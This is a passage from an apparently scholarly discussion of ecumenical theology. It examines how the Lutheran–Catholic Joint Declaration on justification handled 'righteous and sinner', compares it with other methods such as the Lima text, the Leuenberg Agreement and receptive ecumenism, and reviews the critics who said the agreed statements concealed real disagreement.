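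- **Incompatible claims that no longer divide.** At least one of the two is false, but the churches have decided that they can live with the contradiction, as the pope did in 1607.

All three readings can satisfy the conditions in paragraph 14. But on the third, each church has to regard the other's explication as partly mistaken. Some Lutherans would not accept an agreement of that kind. The Kinki church in Japan believed the old disputes could end only if one position turned out to be true and the other false, according to Jakob Karl Rinderknecht's article *Receiving the Joint Declaration* (Ecumenical Trends, 2020).

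### "At the same time righteous and sinner"

The fourth of the seven topics, in paragraphs 28 to 30 of the Joint Declaration, is the hardest test for these readings. Luther described a Christian as *simul iustus et peccator*, "at the same time righteous and sinner". The dispute is about concupiscence, the pull towards sin that people still feel after baptism.

A baptised man might feel envy when his brother wins a prize they both wanted. The envy comes before he has decided anything, and he does not want to feel it. He refuses to act on it and congratulates his brother.

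For Lutherans the envy is already sin, because God requires undivided love and the man's love is divided. They can point to the commandment against coveting, where the Latin Bible uses the verb *concupiscere*, so God's law seems to forbid the desire itself. Catholics hold that sin always involves a "personal element", which a desire lacks until the person consents to it. In their 1546 decree on original sin, the bishops at Trent acknowledged that Saint Paul sometimes calls concupiscence sin. They explained that it comes from sin and inclines people to sin, but is not truly sin in baptised people, and they condemned anyone who thought otherwise.

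| Question about the man's envy | Lutherans | Catholics |
|---|---|---|
| Is it contrary to what God intended for people? | Yes | Yes |
| Will he have to struggle against such desires all his life? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it separate him from God? | No | No |
| Is it sin in the proper sense? | Yes | No, because he has not consented to it |
| Why does it not separate him from God? | God forgives it | It does not deserve damnation |

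The first reading works quite well for the fourth question. If Lutherans use "sin" for anything in a person that conflicts with God's will, and Catholics use it for something a person wills, then their "yes" and "no" answer different questions. The German study of 1986, quoted in the Declaration's appendix, treats what is "no longer sin in the real sense" in the language of Trent as equivalent to "controlled sin" in Lutheran language.

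The last question is harder to explain as a difference in wording. In paragraph 29, Lutherans write that the remaining sin "no longer brings damnation" because God forgives it, which implies that without forgiveness it would. In paragraph 30, Catholics write that the inclination does not merit eternal death. The two sides therefore appear to disagree about whether the man's envy needs pardon, whatever they call it. Yet both would tell him to resist the feeling and trust in God's mercy. The third reading seems the most accurate on this point, since the contradiction is real but makes little difference to how either church would counsel him.

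In *St. Paul and Ecumenism*, Murray (2010) shows that Luther's phrase has two senses. In the stronger sense, believers are wholly righteous when God looks at them in Christ and wholly sinful when considered apart from Christ. In the weaker sense, they are forgiven but not yet free from all sin. Catholics can accept the weaker sense without much trouble, since they also ask God for forgiveness every day. Murray criticises paragraph 29 for conflating the two senses, and also rejects the idea that the wider dispute over justification is just a problem of translation. Lutherans start from the fact that God accepts people, while Catholics start from how God's grace changes them, and the two accounts do not easily correspond.

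### The Vatican's objection and the Annex

The Vatican officials listed their difficulties in order of importance and put "righteous and sinner" first. According to the Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity, baptism takes away everything that is really sin, so paragraph 29's explanation that believers "remain also totally sinners" is not acceptable to Catholics. The officials found it difficult to see how this teaching could escape Trent's condemnations, so they withheld the verdict that paragraph 41 gives for all seven topics, that the condemnations do not apply.

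The officials also objected to the German text's use of *Gottwidrigkeit* ("contradiction to God" or "opposition to God" in the English versions) to describe what remains in baptised people. They wrote that Lutherans and Catholics understand the word differently, so that it "becomes, in fact, equivocal".

This objection threatens C as well as L and K, because the phrase also occurs in the joint confession in paragraph 28. If the phrase has two meanings, the two churches affirmed different statements when they signed the same sentence. L may then be compatible with the Lutheran version of C, and K with the Catholic version, without there being a shared statement that both are compatible with.

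The Declaration's appendix contains evidence for the officials' view. It quotes German Lutherans welcoming the 1986 study's description of concupiscence as a "contradiction to God" because the description "thus qualifies it as sin". In paragraph 30 of the Declaration, Catholics use nearly the same phrase while denying that concupiscence is sin.

Rinderknecht recounts in Ecumenical Trends that the reply surprised and disappointed Lutheran officials. In November 1998 the Lutheran bishop Johannes Hanselmann and Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, began drafting clarifications with two other theologians. These became the Annex, which left the Declaration's wording unchanged and explained how to read it.

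The drafters first stated a sense in which both churches can use Luther's phrase. The Holy Spirit truly renews believers inwardly, and they "do not remain sinners in this sense". But believers would be wrong to claim that they are without sin, and they still pray for mercy. "To this extent", both Lutherans and Catholics can call a Christian righteous and a sinner. This is close to Murray's weaker sense. The drafters did not ask Catholics to affirm that believers are totally sinners.

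The Lutherans and Catholics then defined "concupiscence" as each side used it. In the Lutheran confessions it means a person's self-seeking desire, which the confessions regard as sin in the light of God's law. In Catholic teaching it means an inclination that remains after baptism, comes from sin and presses towards sin. With these definitions, "concupiscence is sin" and "concupiscence is not sin" no longer contradict each other on their face, because the word refers to a different thing in each sentence. Lutherans could also recognise part of the Catholic view, that desire can become "the opening through which sin attacks".

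The drafters wrote only that people have a tendency to oppose God, which both churches regard as contrary to God's original design, and did not define "opposition to God" in the same way for each side. They also put two descriptions of sin next to each other. The first, that sin "has a personal character" and leads to separation from God, is how Catholics speak. The second, that sin is "the selfish desire of the old person", is nearer to the Lutheran view. One could argue from the first description that the man's unwanted envy is not sin, and from the second that it is. The drafters did not address whether the envy needs pardon.

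The Vatican's doctrinal office nevertheless accepted the clarifications, as Murray notes, and the signing could go ahead. The two sides had agreed that the difference should not lead to condemnation, without saying whether they considered L and K compatible on every point or were tolerating a contradiction.

### Verdicts with an "if"

Phrases such as "in this sense" and "to this extent" make a verdict conditional. Theologians in the dialogues made similar conditional judgements about the old condemnations, holding that a condemnation still applies if the other side means X but not if it means Y.

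Sometimes the doubt is about what the other church teaches. In the Vatican evaluation of 1992, for example, the force of four canons depended on whether Lutherans leave a person's acceptance of grace any essential role. Lutherans said in paragraph 21 of the Joint Declaration that believers are personally involved, but this did not quite satisfy the Vatican officials in 1998. They asked how such involvement fits with the claim that people receive justification "merely passively".

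In other cases, it is unclear what the condemnation means. Canon 20 concerns the duty to keep the commandments of God and of the church. A committee of German Lutherans, quoted in the appendix, distinguished several meanings. The canon does not apply to Lutherans if the bishops meant that Christians are bound to keep God's commandments, because Lutherans teach the same. It does apply if they meant that faith saves only on condition that people keep the commandments. The committee saw no difference over the church's own commandments as long as these simply express God's commandments. Otherwise, the canon would apply to Lutherans here too.

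A verdict like this is useful because it doesn't require proof of what the bishops had in mind in 1547, but anyone applying it has to find out which meaning a particular preacher or textbook uses. Reporting only that the canon "no longer applies" omits this condition and makes a limited judgement general.

### What kind of agreement this is

Many theologians regard differentiated consensus as an advance in method, but they have had to explain after the fact what it means. *Doctrine, dynamic and difference* (De Witte, 2010) examines how Lutherans and Catholics drew closer, how the consensus took shape in the Declaration, and what its critics and defenders argued. It then turns to the concept of doctrinal difference itself. This is a sensible focus, because the signatories had used the word "difference" both for choices of vocabulary and for disagreements about why God does not condemn a person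 for envy.

The Lutheran theologian George Lindbeck, who spent much of his career in dialogue with Catholics, offered one explanation in *The Nature of Doctrine* (1984). He proposed that doctrines work mainly as rules that govern how a community speaks and acts, like the grammar of a language, though people usually take them to be claims about how things are. Two rules can conflict without either being mistaken. In Lindbeck's example, "Drive on the left" and "Drive on the right" contradict each other, but one is binding in Britain and the other in the United States.

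Murray applies this to justification. The Lutheran and Catholic teachings conflict when read as claims, because Lutherans put God's acceptance before any change in a person's life and Catholics treat justification as the result of that change. In 1541, Catholic and Protestant theologians meeting at Regensburg tried to combine the two by describing a double righteousness, with forgiveness at the start and transformation at the end. Luther rejected the result because it still made God's favour depend partly on how a person had changed. The teachings are compatible when read as rules, because a preacher can follow both the Lutheran rule against speaking as though people earn God's acceptance and the Catholic rule against speaking as though grace leaves people unchanged.

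The same approach makes sense of "righteous and sinner". Luther's phrase is a warning to believers not to rely on their own goodness, and the Catholic denial is a warning not to belittle what God has done in baptism. But many Lutherans and Catholics think they are also stating a fact about the man's envy. Lindbeck's theory explains how they can follow each other's rules, but it does not settle which of them is right about the fact.

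Rinderknecht (2016), in *The Catholic Blend Sin and the JDDJ*, takes another approach, using cognitive linguistics. A "blend" is a concept that people form by combining parts of more familiar ones. Rinderknecht finds that the Catholic concept of sin combines the idea of a stain with that of an offence for which a child loses an inheritance. This concept depends on the belief that baptism gives people new birth as God's children. The Catholic denial that concupiscence is sin follows from the concept, because concupiscence remains in baptised people who are still God's children and heirs, so it cannot be the kind of thing that disinherits them.

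Some Lutherans have charged that the bishops at Trent underestimated concupiscence. Rinderknecht disagrees, because the bishops understood justification both as a state a person is in and as a path the person still has to travel. On that view, a Christian can be truly free of sin in the Catholic sense and still have a long struggle ahead, and Catholics can accept the Lutheran position within the consensus.

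The theologian Robert Masson, in an endorsement of Rinderknecht's book, considers this a more promising route than Lindbeck's to "doctrinal reconciliation without capitulation". It still treats both sides' teachings as claims about reality, as most of their members would want. It also supports the second reading better than an appeal to vocabulary alone, because it shows why each answer makes sense within its own set of concepts. But two answers can each follow from their own concepts without both being true. A Lutheran who fully understands why Catholics do not call the envy sin can still believe that the man needs God's pardon for it.

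## Other ways churches and faiths have recorded disagreement

The Joint Declaration suited two churches with one central dispute and a list of old condemnations to work through. Churches have developed other methods for the many disagreements that involve more than two parties, or parties who do not want to agree.

### Convergence: the Lima text

The World Council of Churches' *Baptism, Eucharist and Ministry* (1982) is the most ambitious attempt to include everyone. It is often called the Lima text, after the city where theologians completed it. The Council had about three hundred member churches at the time. Its Faith and Order Commission, which works on doctrine, also included Catholic theologians, although the Catholic Church is not a member of the Council.

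The commissioners drew on fifty years of studies and on comments from over a hundred churches on an earlier draft. They approved the final version unanimously on 12 January 1982, according to the encyclopedia article *Lima Text*. But they voted only on whether the text was mature enough to send to the churches, and probably none of them would have endorsed every phrase. In the preface they wrote that the churches had not yet fully reached "consensus" and called the result "convergence".

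The numbered paragraphs contain what the drafters thought churches could say together. Beneath some of these, the drafters added a commentary noting either a historical difference they considered overcome or a dispute that was still open. The commentary differs from the explications in the Joint Declaration because the commission wrote all of it, and no church describes its own position there.

The drafters conceded something to each side on baptism. They called baptism on a personal profession of faith "the most clearly attested pattern in the New Testament documents", as Baptists have long argued, but added that the apostles' churches may have baptised infants too. In the commentary, they placed "the real distinction" between churches that baptise people at any age and churches that baptise only those who can confess the faith for themselves. This is more accurate than the usual contrast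 between infant and adult baptism, because all these churches baptise adult converts. The drafters also asked churches that baptise infants, in effect, to stop doing so "indiscriminately", and asked Baptists to show more visibly that children are under God's protection.

They were less even-handed in paragraph 13, where they wrote that churches must avoid any practice "which might be interpreted as 're-baptism'". Baptists who baptise a former Catholic do not think they are repeating a baptism, so the rule would require them to give up a practice because of how other churches interpret it. The commentary explains that some churches baptise newcomers from other traditions because they insist on a particular form of baptism or doubt other churches' sacraments and ministries. It leaves out the main Baptist reason, that faith must come before baptism.

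The commission asked every church for an official response by the end of 1984. Its first question was how far each church could "recognize in this text the faith of the Church through the ages", which is broader than asking whether the text matched the church's own confession. More than 180 churches eventually replied, and the World Council published their responses in six volumes, so churches that objected could do so in their own words and at any length.

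Some objections to the Lima text conflicted with each other. Baptists had reason to think that the text was too generous to infant baptism. The Eastern Orthodox/Roman Catholic Consultation, an official group of theologians in the United States, wanted more about the faith of the church, into which infants are baptised. Its paper *An Agreed Statement on the Lima Document*, in the version on the website of the USCCB (the American Catholic bishops' conference), says that it was "not sufficient" to treat this only under baptismal practice. Readers who have only the Lima text will see none of these replies, and the six volumes of responses are a lot to read.

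### Fellowship without a shared confession: Leuenberg

Lutheran and Reformed churches in Europe had already gone further with a much shorter text. Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli met at Marburg in 1529 and failed to agree on the Lord's Supper. Their successors also condemned one another's teaching on how Christ is both divine and human, and on predestination, the doctrine that God chose in advance whom to save.

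The *Agreement between Reformation churches in Europe (The Leuenberg Agreement)* (1973) begins with the rule that agreement on the right teaching of the gospel and the right administration of the sacraments is necessary and sufficient for unity. It then gives a common account of the gospel and a joint statement on each of the three old disputes. Wherever churches accept these statements, the condemnations are "inapplicable". Churches that assent grant each other "table and pulpit fellowship", which means they share communion and recognise each other's ordinations.

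Each church also keeps its own confession, since the agreement is "not to be regarded as a new confession of faith". A Lutheran pastor can still teach from the Augsburg Confession, and a Reformed pastor from the Heidelberg Catechism.

Raiser (2023), a participant in the process, notes in *Church Fellowship* that people often describe the Leuenberg method as differentiated consensus. The method combines agreement with continuing difference, but it has almost none of the paired explanations found in the Joint Declaration. The closest example is a paragraph on Christ, which credits the Reformed with a concern for his "unimpaired divinity and humanity" and Lutherans with a concern for "the unity of his person".

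The churches reached agreement on predestination partly by excluding a position. They wrote that the biblical witness to Christ forbids the idea of an eternal decree condemning particular people. The Canons of Dort, which Dutch Reformed leaders and foreign guests adopted in 1619, teach that God decided from eternity to pass some people by and to condemn them for their sins. A Reformed Christian who still believes this will find that the agreement rejects the belief without describing it.

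The signatories listed ministry and ordination, baptismal practice, and the relation between law and gospel as unresolved differences that persist "without being grounds for division", and they committed themselves to further study. They had judged how serious these differences were before they finished discussing them. They also observed that differences in worship and church order are "often more deeply felt in the congregations" than the doctrinal ones, so a disagreement that theologians rank low can still matter a great deal to church members.

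The method works only among churches that accept the opening rule. Catholics and Orthodox believe that full unity also requires bishops who stand in succession to the apostles, so for them an unresolved difference about ordination is a reason not to share communion yet.

### The bread left on the plate

Suppose some consecrated bread is left over after a communion service. Catholics believe it is still the body of Christ, so they keep it in a tabernacle, take it to the sick and pray before it. Lutherans teach that Christ's body is truly present with the bread as people eat and drink, but many would not say that it remains there afterwards. Reformed Christians who follow John Calvin hold that believers truly receive Christ through the Holy Spirit, but that he is not contained in the bread. Many Baptists see the meal mainly as a way to remember Christ's death.

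The Lima text first gives a joint statement: "The Church confesses Christ's real, living and active presence in the eucharist." Its commentary then records that many churches believe the bread and wine become Christ's body and blood "in a real though mysterious manner", while others affirm a real presence but do not tie it "so definitely" to the bread and wine. The commentary leaves the churches to decide whether the joint statement has room for both beliefs.

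A later paragraph deals with the leftover bread. Some churches stress that Christ's presence continues after the service, while others emphasise the act of eating and drinking. The drafters asked churches to respect one another's customs. They also suggested that preachers remind people that the bread is kept mainly for the sick and the absent, and that churches recognise that the best way to honour it is to eat it.

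The Leuenberg signatories agreed that Christ "imparts himself in his body and blood" with bread and wine, and gives himself "unreservedly to all who receive" them. This touches on an old test question, whether an unbeliever who takes communion receives Christ's body. Lutherans said yes, to the unbeliever's harm. Calvin said that Christ is offered to everyone but received only through faith. The signatories went on to say that "faith receives the Lord's Supper for salvation, unfaith for judgement." Both sides can accept this because it leaves open whether the unbeliever receives Christ himself or only the bread and wine.

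The Lutherans and Reformed then wrote that communion with Christ cannot be separated from eating and drinking, and that discussing the manner of his presence apart from that act risks obscuring the meaning of the Supper. This excludes the question of whether Christ remains present in the leftover bread. The exclusion matters little to Lutherans and Reformed, who don't normally pray in front of the consecrated bread, but a Catholic would read it as a ruling against Catholic practice.

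The Lima text records that churches disagree about the communion bread, but not which churches hold which view or whether the disagreement should keep them apart. The Leuenberg Agreement says that Lutherans and Reformed may share communion without explaining what they had disagreed about.

The Baptist view is missing from both. All the positions in the Lima commentary affirm that Christ is really present. The Lima text does call the Eucharist a "memorial", but it uses the word for a celebration in which Christ's sacrifice takes effect now, which is more than many Baptists mean by it.

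### Two titles for Mary

Sometimes the parties disagree about a formula and discover that they share the belief behind it. In 431, the Council of Ephesus upheld the title "Mother of God" for Mary and condemned Nestorius, the archbishop of Constantinople, who preferred "Mother of Christ". His opponents feared that his wording divided Christ into a divine Son and a human Jesus. The Church of the East, which grew up in Mesopotamia and Persia, did not accept the condemnation. Its theologians worried that "Mother of God" confused the human with the divine, as though God had begun to exist in Mary's womb.

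In the *Common Christological Declaration*, John Paul II and Mar Dinkha IV (1994) addressed both fears. The pope and the patriarch of the Assyrian Church of the East confessed together that Christ's divinity and humanity are united in one person, "without confusion or change, without division or separation". The words "without confusion or change" address the Assyrian worry, and "without division or separation" the Catholic one. The two leaders also ruled out the view that Christ was an "ordinary man" whom God had adopted.

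The two leaders turned to Mary's titles only after this. They wrote that Mary's child was always the Son of God, and that this is why Assyrians pray to her as "the Mother of Christ our God and Saviour", while Catholics call her both "Mother of God" and "Mother of Christ". They recognised "the legitimacy and rightness of these expressions of the same faith". This goes further than the Joint Declaration's "they do not thereby deny", since each leader calls the other church's title right, and neither church has to change its prayers. It helped that the Assyrian title already identifies Christ as God, which "Mother of Christ" alone does not.

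This method depends on which formulas the parties choose to discuss. Theologians in the Church of the East have traditionally taught that Christ has two *qnome*, a Syriac word for the concrete reality of a nature. Western readers have often taken it to mean two persons, the error they suspected. The two leaders did not mention the word in their declaration, so they did not explain how Catholics should understand it.

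Agreement about Christ was also not enough for full communion. The leaders wrote that full communion requires unanimity on the faith, the sacraments and the constitution of the Church, and that they could not yet celebrate the Eucharist together. They set up a committee to continue the talks. In 2001 the Vatican issued guidelines on sharing sacraments between Assyrians and Chaldean Catholics, who have a common heritage. CNEWA's *Relations between the Catholic Church and the Assyrian Church of the East* reprints the guidelines alongside the declaration.

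### Adding signatures to a finished text

Other churches wanted to join the Joint Declaration after 1999. Lutherans, Catholics, Methodists and Reformed met in Columbus, Ohio, in 2001 to discuss how. Rinderknecht, in Ecumenical Trends, summarises a paper that the Lutheran theologian Theodor Dieter gave there. Dieter described two routes. A church could declare that it agreed with the shared statements, or everyone could reopen the dialogue, work through the newcomer's own history and concerns, and ask all the churches to approve the result.

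The second route quickly becomes unmanageable because *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two parties have one relationship to examine, and five have ten. Each pair may have its own quarrels, and some have their own condemnations. The churches compromised by having the newcomer write a statement and the existing partners sign a short text welcoming it.

The World Methodist Council (2006) accepted the shared paragraphs on all seven disputed topics. It also accepted the Lutheran and Catholic explanations, and did "not consider these diverse emphases sufficient cause for division". It then added Methodist emphases, including John Wesley's teaching on "Christian perfection", that God can fill a person with love for God and neighbour. This may alarm a Lutheran who believes Christians remain sinners all their lives. The Methodists therefore explained that a person filled with this love can still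 be ignorant, mistaken or tempted, and that even sanctified believers struggle with sin throughout life. These qualifications resemble the denials in the Joint Declaration, but no Lutheran paragraph follows on whether they are enough.

The World Communion of Reformed Churches (2017) followed the same pattern. Its members see God's law chiefly as a guide for believers and, unlike Lutherans, do not contrast it sharply with the gospel. They also argue that justice is "already entailed theologically in justification", not just something that justified people should go on to pursue. One of their reasons is that the New Testament uses the same Greek word, *dikaiosyne*, for righteousness and justice. Rinderknecht points out that their argument introduced a new subject in a format that gave the other churches no chance to discuss it.

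The Reformed churches also changed the emphasis of the Joint Declaration when they joined it. In restating paragraph 16, they wrote that people are justified "by faith alone", a phrase the Declaration itself presents only as a Lutheran emphasis.

In 2006 the Lutherans and Catholics welcomed the Methodist statement as one that "declares and demonstrates" agreement with the basic truths. In 2017 the Methodists joined them in welcoming the Reformed statement in nearly the same words. None of them judged the newcomers' emphases one by one, so some old disputes between the Methodists and the Reformed went unexamined. Methodists teach that God makes grace available to everyone, and that it "assists" but does not "force" a person's response. The Reformed trace a believer's response and perseverance to God's gift and link them to election. Wesley and his Calvinist contemporaries argued fiercely over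 this difference, but neither statement mentions the argument.

The Anglicans did less. In April 2016 the Anglican Consultative Council passed a resolution that "welcomes and affirms the substance" of the Joint Declaration, and the Archbishop of Canterbury presented it to Lutherans and Catholics in October 2017. The resolution refers to earlier Anglican dialogues with both churches and adds no Anglican emphases. Rinderknecht considers all three affiliations one-sided and notes that they do not clear anyone of a sixteenth-century condemnation. He still regards them as genuine reception, meaning communities have taken up the text and can build on it.

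Orthodox Christians have a more basic difficulty with the choice between "faith alone" and "faith and works." Orthodox theologians often observe that it arose in a Western argument that treats salvation as a legal matter. They speak instead of *theosis*, a person's growing share in the life of God, in which faith and works are inseparable. An Orthodox Christian pressed to choose will probably reject "faith alone" and so appear to take the Catholic side, which would conceal their objection to the question itself.

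Lutherans and Orthodox have therefore compared different concepts. The Lutheran-Orthodox Joint Commission's *Authority in and of the Church* (1998) notes that in 1995 the two sides still needed to explore "their different concepts" of *synergeia* (human cooperation with God) in Orthodox teaching and *sola fide* (faith alone) in Lutheran teaching. Julija Vidovic's article *An Orthodox Perspective on the Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification* (2019) sets out an Orthodox approach to the Declaration and then examines three dialogues between Orthodox and Reformation churches for the same approach. Both texts allow an Orthodox account to start from something other than the Lutheran–Catholic dispute, which a statement of association could not easily do.

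### Learning and reading without agreement

Since the mid-2000s, Paul Murray, the Catholic theologian who distinguished two senses of "righteous and sinner", has developed an approach called receptive ecumenism. Its participants set aside what the other church would have to change and ask what their own church does badly, and whether another church could teach it to do better.

In receptive ecumenism, a church looks for practices it could adopt from another church. For example, lay Catholics have little formal say in how a bishop governs, while Methodists make many decisions in conferences where lay people vote. In an ordinary dialogue, delegates might compare what the two churches teach about authority. In receptive ecumenism, Catholics would study how the conferences work and ask how much of the practice they could adopt without abandoning their teaching about bishops. The result would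 be a proposal for reforming the Catholic Church, and Methodists would not need to sign it.

The World Methodist Council expressed a similar attitude in a message written before its 2006 statement, though it did not name the method. The Council wrote of an "exchange of gifts" and said that Methodists had "much to learn and accept from the Catholic Church". In *Receptive Hermeneutics in the Dialogue between Roman Catholic and Eastern Orthodox Christians*, Buttigieg (2020) uses receptive ecumenism as a starting point for new approaches to that dialogue.

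The approach makes people describe another tradition's strengths, which arguments about doctrine rarely do. But participants choose what to learn, and they may pick whatever supports reforms they already wanted. Catholics who admire Methodist conferences do not have to mention Christian perfection or decide whether the remaining differences are serious.

In Scriptural Reasoning, a small group of Jews, Christians and Muslims reads short passages from the Hebrew Bible, the New Testament and the Qur'an on a common theme. Someone from the relevant tradition usually introduces each passage, and then anyone may question or comment on any passage. The Jewish philosopher Peter Ochs and the Anglican theologians David Ford and Daniel Hardy helped start the practice in the 1990s, and Muslim scholars soon joined.

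A group might read about Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son. In Genesis 22 the son is Isaac, who asks where the lamb is and is never told the plan. In the Qur'an's account, in sura 37, Abraham tells his son about the command and the son consents. The passage does not name him, and most Muslims today believe he was Ishmael. In the New Testament's letter to the Hebrews, Abraham is ready to sacrifice Isaac because he trusts God to raise him from the dead. A Jewish reader might ask what the son's consent changes about the test, and a Muslim might ask why Isaac's silence has troubled so many Jewish interpreters.

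Nobody has to reconcile the answers or sign anything. Participants hope to understand one another better and to disagree more intelligently, and many value the friendships that result. The method is limited as a record because most of what people learn is never written down. Participants also speak only for themselves, so a comment from one Muslim reader does not establish what Muslims generally believe. The method suits people who enjoy open-ended discussion of scripture more than those who think only qualified scholars should interpret it.

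The table sets out what someone who was not present could learn from each method.

| Method | Common ground | Difference | Depth | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima text | Joint numbered paragraphs | Drafters' commentary, usually without naming churches | Often left for the churches to decide | Official responses in separate volumes |
| Leuenberg Agreement | Joint account of the gospel and of three old disputes | Mainly a list of topics for study | An explicit verdict that the differences do not divide | None, since churches that disagree can decline to sign |
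| Declaration of 1994 | Joint confession about Christ | Two titles for Mary, each with its reason | Same faith on this point, but not yet full communion | None |
| Association with the Joint Declaration | The existing shared paragraphs | The newcomer's own emphases, if it adds any | Methodists and Reformed declare that the differences do not divide | None |
| Receptive ecumenism | No joint statement needed | Strengths that one's own church lacks | No verdict | Criticism of one's own church |
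| Scriptural Reasoning | No joint statement needed | Different readings of the same passages | No verdict | Open disagreement, which groups seldom write down |

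## The charge that agreed statements hide disagreement

Hundreds of Protestant theologians rejected the Joint Declaration, but someone who read only the declaration would not learn this. Like most agreed texts, it does not record dissent, so its critics published their objections elsewhere. Many of them thought it flattened the dispute over justification much as a careless summary would, but with the authority of two churches behind it.

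### Two protests in Germany

Opposition was strongest among Protestant professors of theology in Germany. Their resistance mattered because, as Lehmann (1998) observed in *Einig im Verständnis der Rechtfertigungsbotschaft?*, a lecture to the German Catholic bishops, professors have something like the full weight of teaching authority in Protestant churches. One of them, Eberhard Jüngel, had already complained in *Um Gottes willen — Klarheit!* ("For God's sake, clarity!") (Jüngel, 1997) that the text played down justification as the test of other teachings.

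Jüngel and Gerhard Ebeling then started an open letter. It had more than 150 signatories early in 1998, according to the German Protestant press service's epd-Dokumentation, *fordern wir dazu auf, die Gemeinsame Erklärung in der vorliegenden Form abzulehnen* (1998). By June it had more than 165, including Jürgen Moltmann, as Christianity Today's *Germany* reported. The signatories argued that the two sides had reached no consensus on justification by faith alone or on the importance of good works for salvation. They asked the churches to reject the Joint Declaration, or at least to deny that it expressed an overall consensus. An English version of the letter appeared as *No consensus on the "Joint declaration on the doctrine of justification"* (1998).

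The Annex of June 1999 provoked a second protest, *Erklärung evangelischer Theologinnen und Theologen* (2000), with 243 signatories. The Berlin pastor Gottfried Martens gives their two main reasons in *Agreement and Disagreement on Justification by Faith Alone* (Martens, 2001): the Federation's member churches had not approved the Annex, and the professors thought it taught Catholic doctrine in Lutheran language.

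### The same words in two senses

The professors' first complaint, that there was no real consensus, rests on an argument about ambiguity:

1. Two churches agree on a doctrine only if they affirm the same claim, and not merely the same sentence.
2. Lutherans and Catholics use some of the decisive words in different senses.
3. The joint paragraphs contain those words.
4. The signatures therefore show that the churches agreed on wording, but not that they agreed on doctrine.

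Vatican officials made a similar point when they objected to "opposition to God". Martens also points to a missing grammatical article. An earlier draft called justification "the" indispensable criterion for the church's teaching. Under Catholic pressure, the drafters changed this to "an" indispensable criterion, and Lutherans protested. The two sides then left out the article in one sentence of the Annex, which calls the doctrine "measure and touchstone for the Christian faith". A Lutheran can read this as "the measure" and a Catholic as "a measure".

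Lehmann replied that consensus should not require agreement on every statement, because the churches would then also need the same language and concepts, and one side would end up submitting to the other. He did not think that every difference was verbal, and he wanted Vatican officials to watch for compromises that existed only in the wording. But he pointed out that the Declaration, the Federation's council and the Vatican had all listed practically the same unfinished questions, about justification as a criterion, sin in justified people, and good works and cooperation with grace. Both churches had stated these disagreements in public, so it is hard to argue that they were hiding them.

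The reply is convincing as long as people read the joint statements together with the explications. Paragraph 18 records that the two sides rank the doctrine differently, so the missing article will not mislead someone who knows that paragraph, but it might mislead someone who sees only the phrase from the Annex. Any joint confession might mislead in the same way when people quote it on its own.

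Martens also has an objection to the format, and this one is harder to answer. The drafters present the doctrinal differences as "concerns" of the two sides. Two people can have different concerns without either being wrong, so the differences look compatible before anyone has compared them. The same format could be used for baptism:

> Baptists and Catholics confess together that Christ commanded baptism. Baptists are concerned to stress personal faith. Catholics are concerned to stress that God acts first.

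Despite this harmonious wording, the two sides would still disagree about whether a Catholic who joins a Baptist church needs to be baptised. The three-part format therefore cannot show by itself that a difference no longer divides the two sides. *Einigung in der Rechtfertigungslehre* frames the open question as whether the remaining differences only elaborate a shared belief or exclude each other.

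The Catholic New Testament scholar Thomas Söding defends the method but concedes part of the charge. He thinks theologians should first describe what the churches share, then describe each tradition so that its members recognise themselves, and then look for a way to understand the other tradition from within their own. Only then can they judge whether the differences are too great for one church. In *Die „Gemeinsame Erklärung zur Rechtfertigungslehre" heute gelesen*, Söding finds the descriptions in the Declaration but not the judgement. He thinks the verdict is correct, because the German study of 1986 had weighed the differences, but that in the Declaration it "hangs in the air a little". The objection therefore counts against the format when churches use it without a separate check, as they largely did in 1999. It must also be possible for a statement to fail that check, as the baptism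 example would.

### Which side gave way

The Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod, a large American church outside the Federation, is among the Declaration's most persistent Lutheran critics. Its online collection, *Responses to Ecumenical Organizations, Discussions and Actions*, still includes its 1999 evaluation, and in 2018 it issued a study-group guide, *Ecumenical Discussions on Justification*. A former assistant to the Synod's president wrote more bluntly in *Betraying the Reformation* (2009) that Lutherans who praise the agreement are "turning a blind eye to reality".

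Martens, whose article appeared in the journal of a Missouri Synod seminary, gives a fuller version of the charge. He believes that the Council of Trent and the Lutheran confessions contradict each other and that the Catholic Church has withdrawn nothing the council taught. He argues that any statement Catholics can sign without withdrawing anything must agree with Trent, so Lutherans who sign it have given way. He quotes Cardinal Ratzinger, who said that Lutheran teaching escapes Trent's condemnations only if Lutherans explain it "in a way that complies with this measure".

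Cardinal Edward Cassidy, who signed for the Vatican, rejected the charge in Christianity Today's *Lutheran-Catholic Declaration Better Way of Dialogue says Vatican* (1999). He said the two sides had written the Annex together, and it quotes the Formula of Concord and never mentions Trent. This is a weak defence, since a text can repeat a council's teaching without naming the council. When asked whether anything in the Annex contradicted Trent, Cassidy answered, "Absolutely not, otherwise how could we do it?"

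A Missouri Synod Lutheran could take that answer as an admission that the Lutherans had given way. But the argument works only if Trent and the Lutheran confessions contradict each other, and the dialogues had set out to examine whether they do. The Lutherans withdrew nothing from their confessions either, so the same reasoning would show that the Catholics had given way.

The charge therefore has to be tested on particular sentences, and Martens gives a good example. In the Formula of Concord, Lutherans rejected Trent's decree by name, along with any teaching "that our good works preserve salvation". In paragraph 38 of the Declaration, Catholics explain that good works help a believer to keep the righteousness God has given. The signatories declare that the old condemnation doesn't apply to this explanation, but Martens finds that they don't say why.

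The Annex came close to giving an argument. It cited a nearby passage of the Formula, which says that Christians should do good works so that they do not fall from their calling by sinning again. But a person may be able to lose salvation through sin without being able to keep it through good works. The Annex needed either another argument or an admission that the two sides still disagreed. The method allows for both, so the fault is in how the Annex used it.

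Martens also objects to the outline. He holds that God justifies sinners by condemning them through the law and forgiving them through the gospel. The drafters made law and gospel the fifth of seven topics, and in his view the rest of the outline follows the Catholic idea of justification as a lifelong process. Söding reports a similar complaint from SELK, a German Lutheran church outside the Federation. If these critics are right, the drafters could have described each Lutheran belief correctly and still have put the beliefs in a Catholic order. This is a problem for any method that puts two traditions under one set of headings. It would help if each side could also say which heading it would have put first and why.

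Some Catholics think their own side gave way. In *Engrafted into Christ* (2005), the theologian Christopher Malloy bases his case on a definition from the Council of Trent, which taught that justification has a "single formal cause", the thing that makes a person righteous as heat makes water hot. Trent identified this cause as a righteousness that God gives and that is then really in the person. Lutherans hold that God accepts people because of Christ's righteousness, which stays distinct from any change in them. The signatories cleared the Lutheran teaching of Trent's condemnations without asking Lutherans to accept the definition. Malloy argues that this treats a defined Catholic doctrine as optional.

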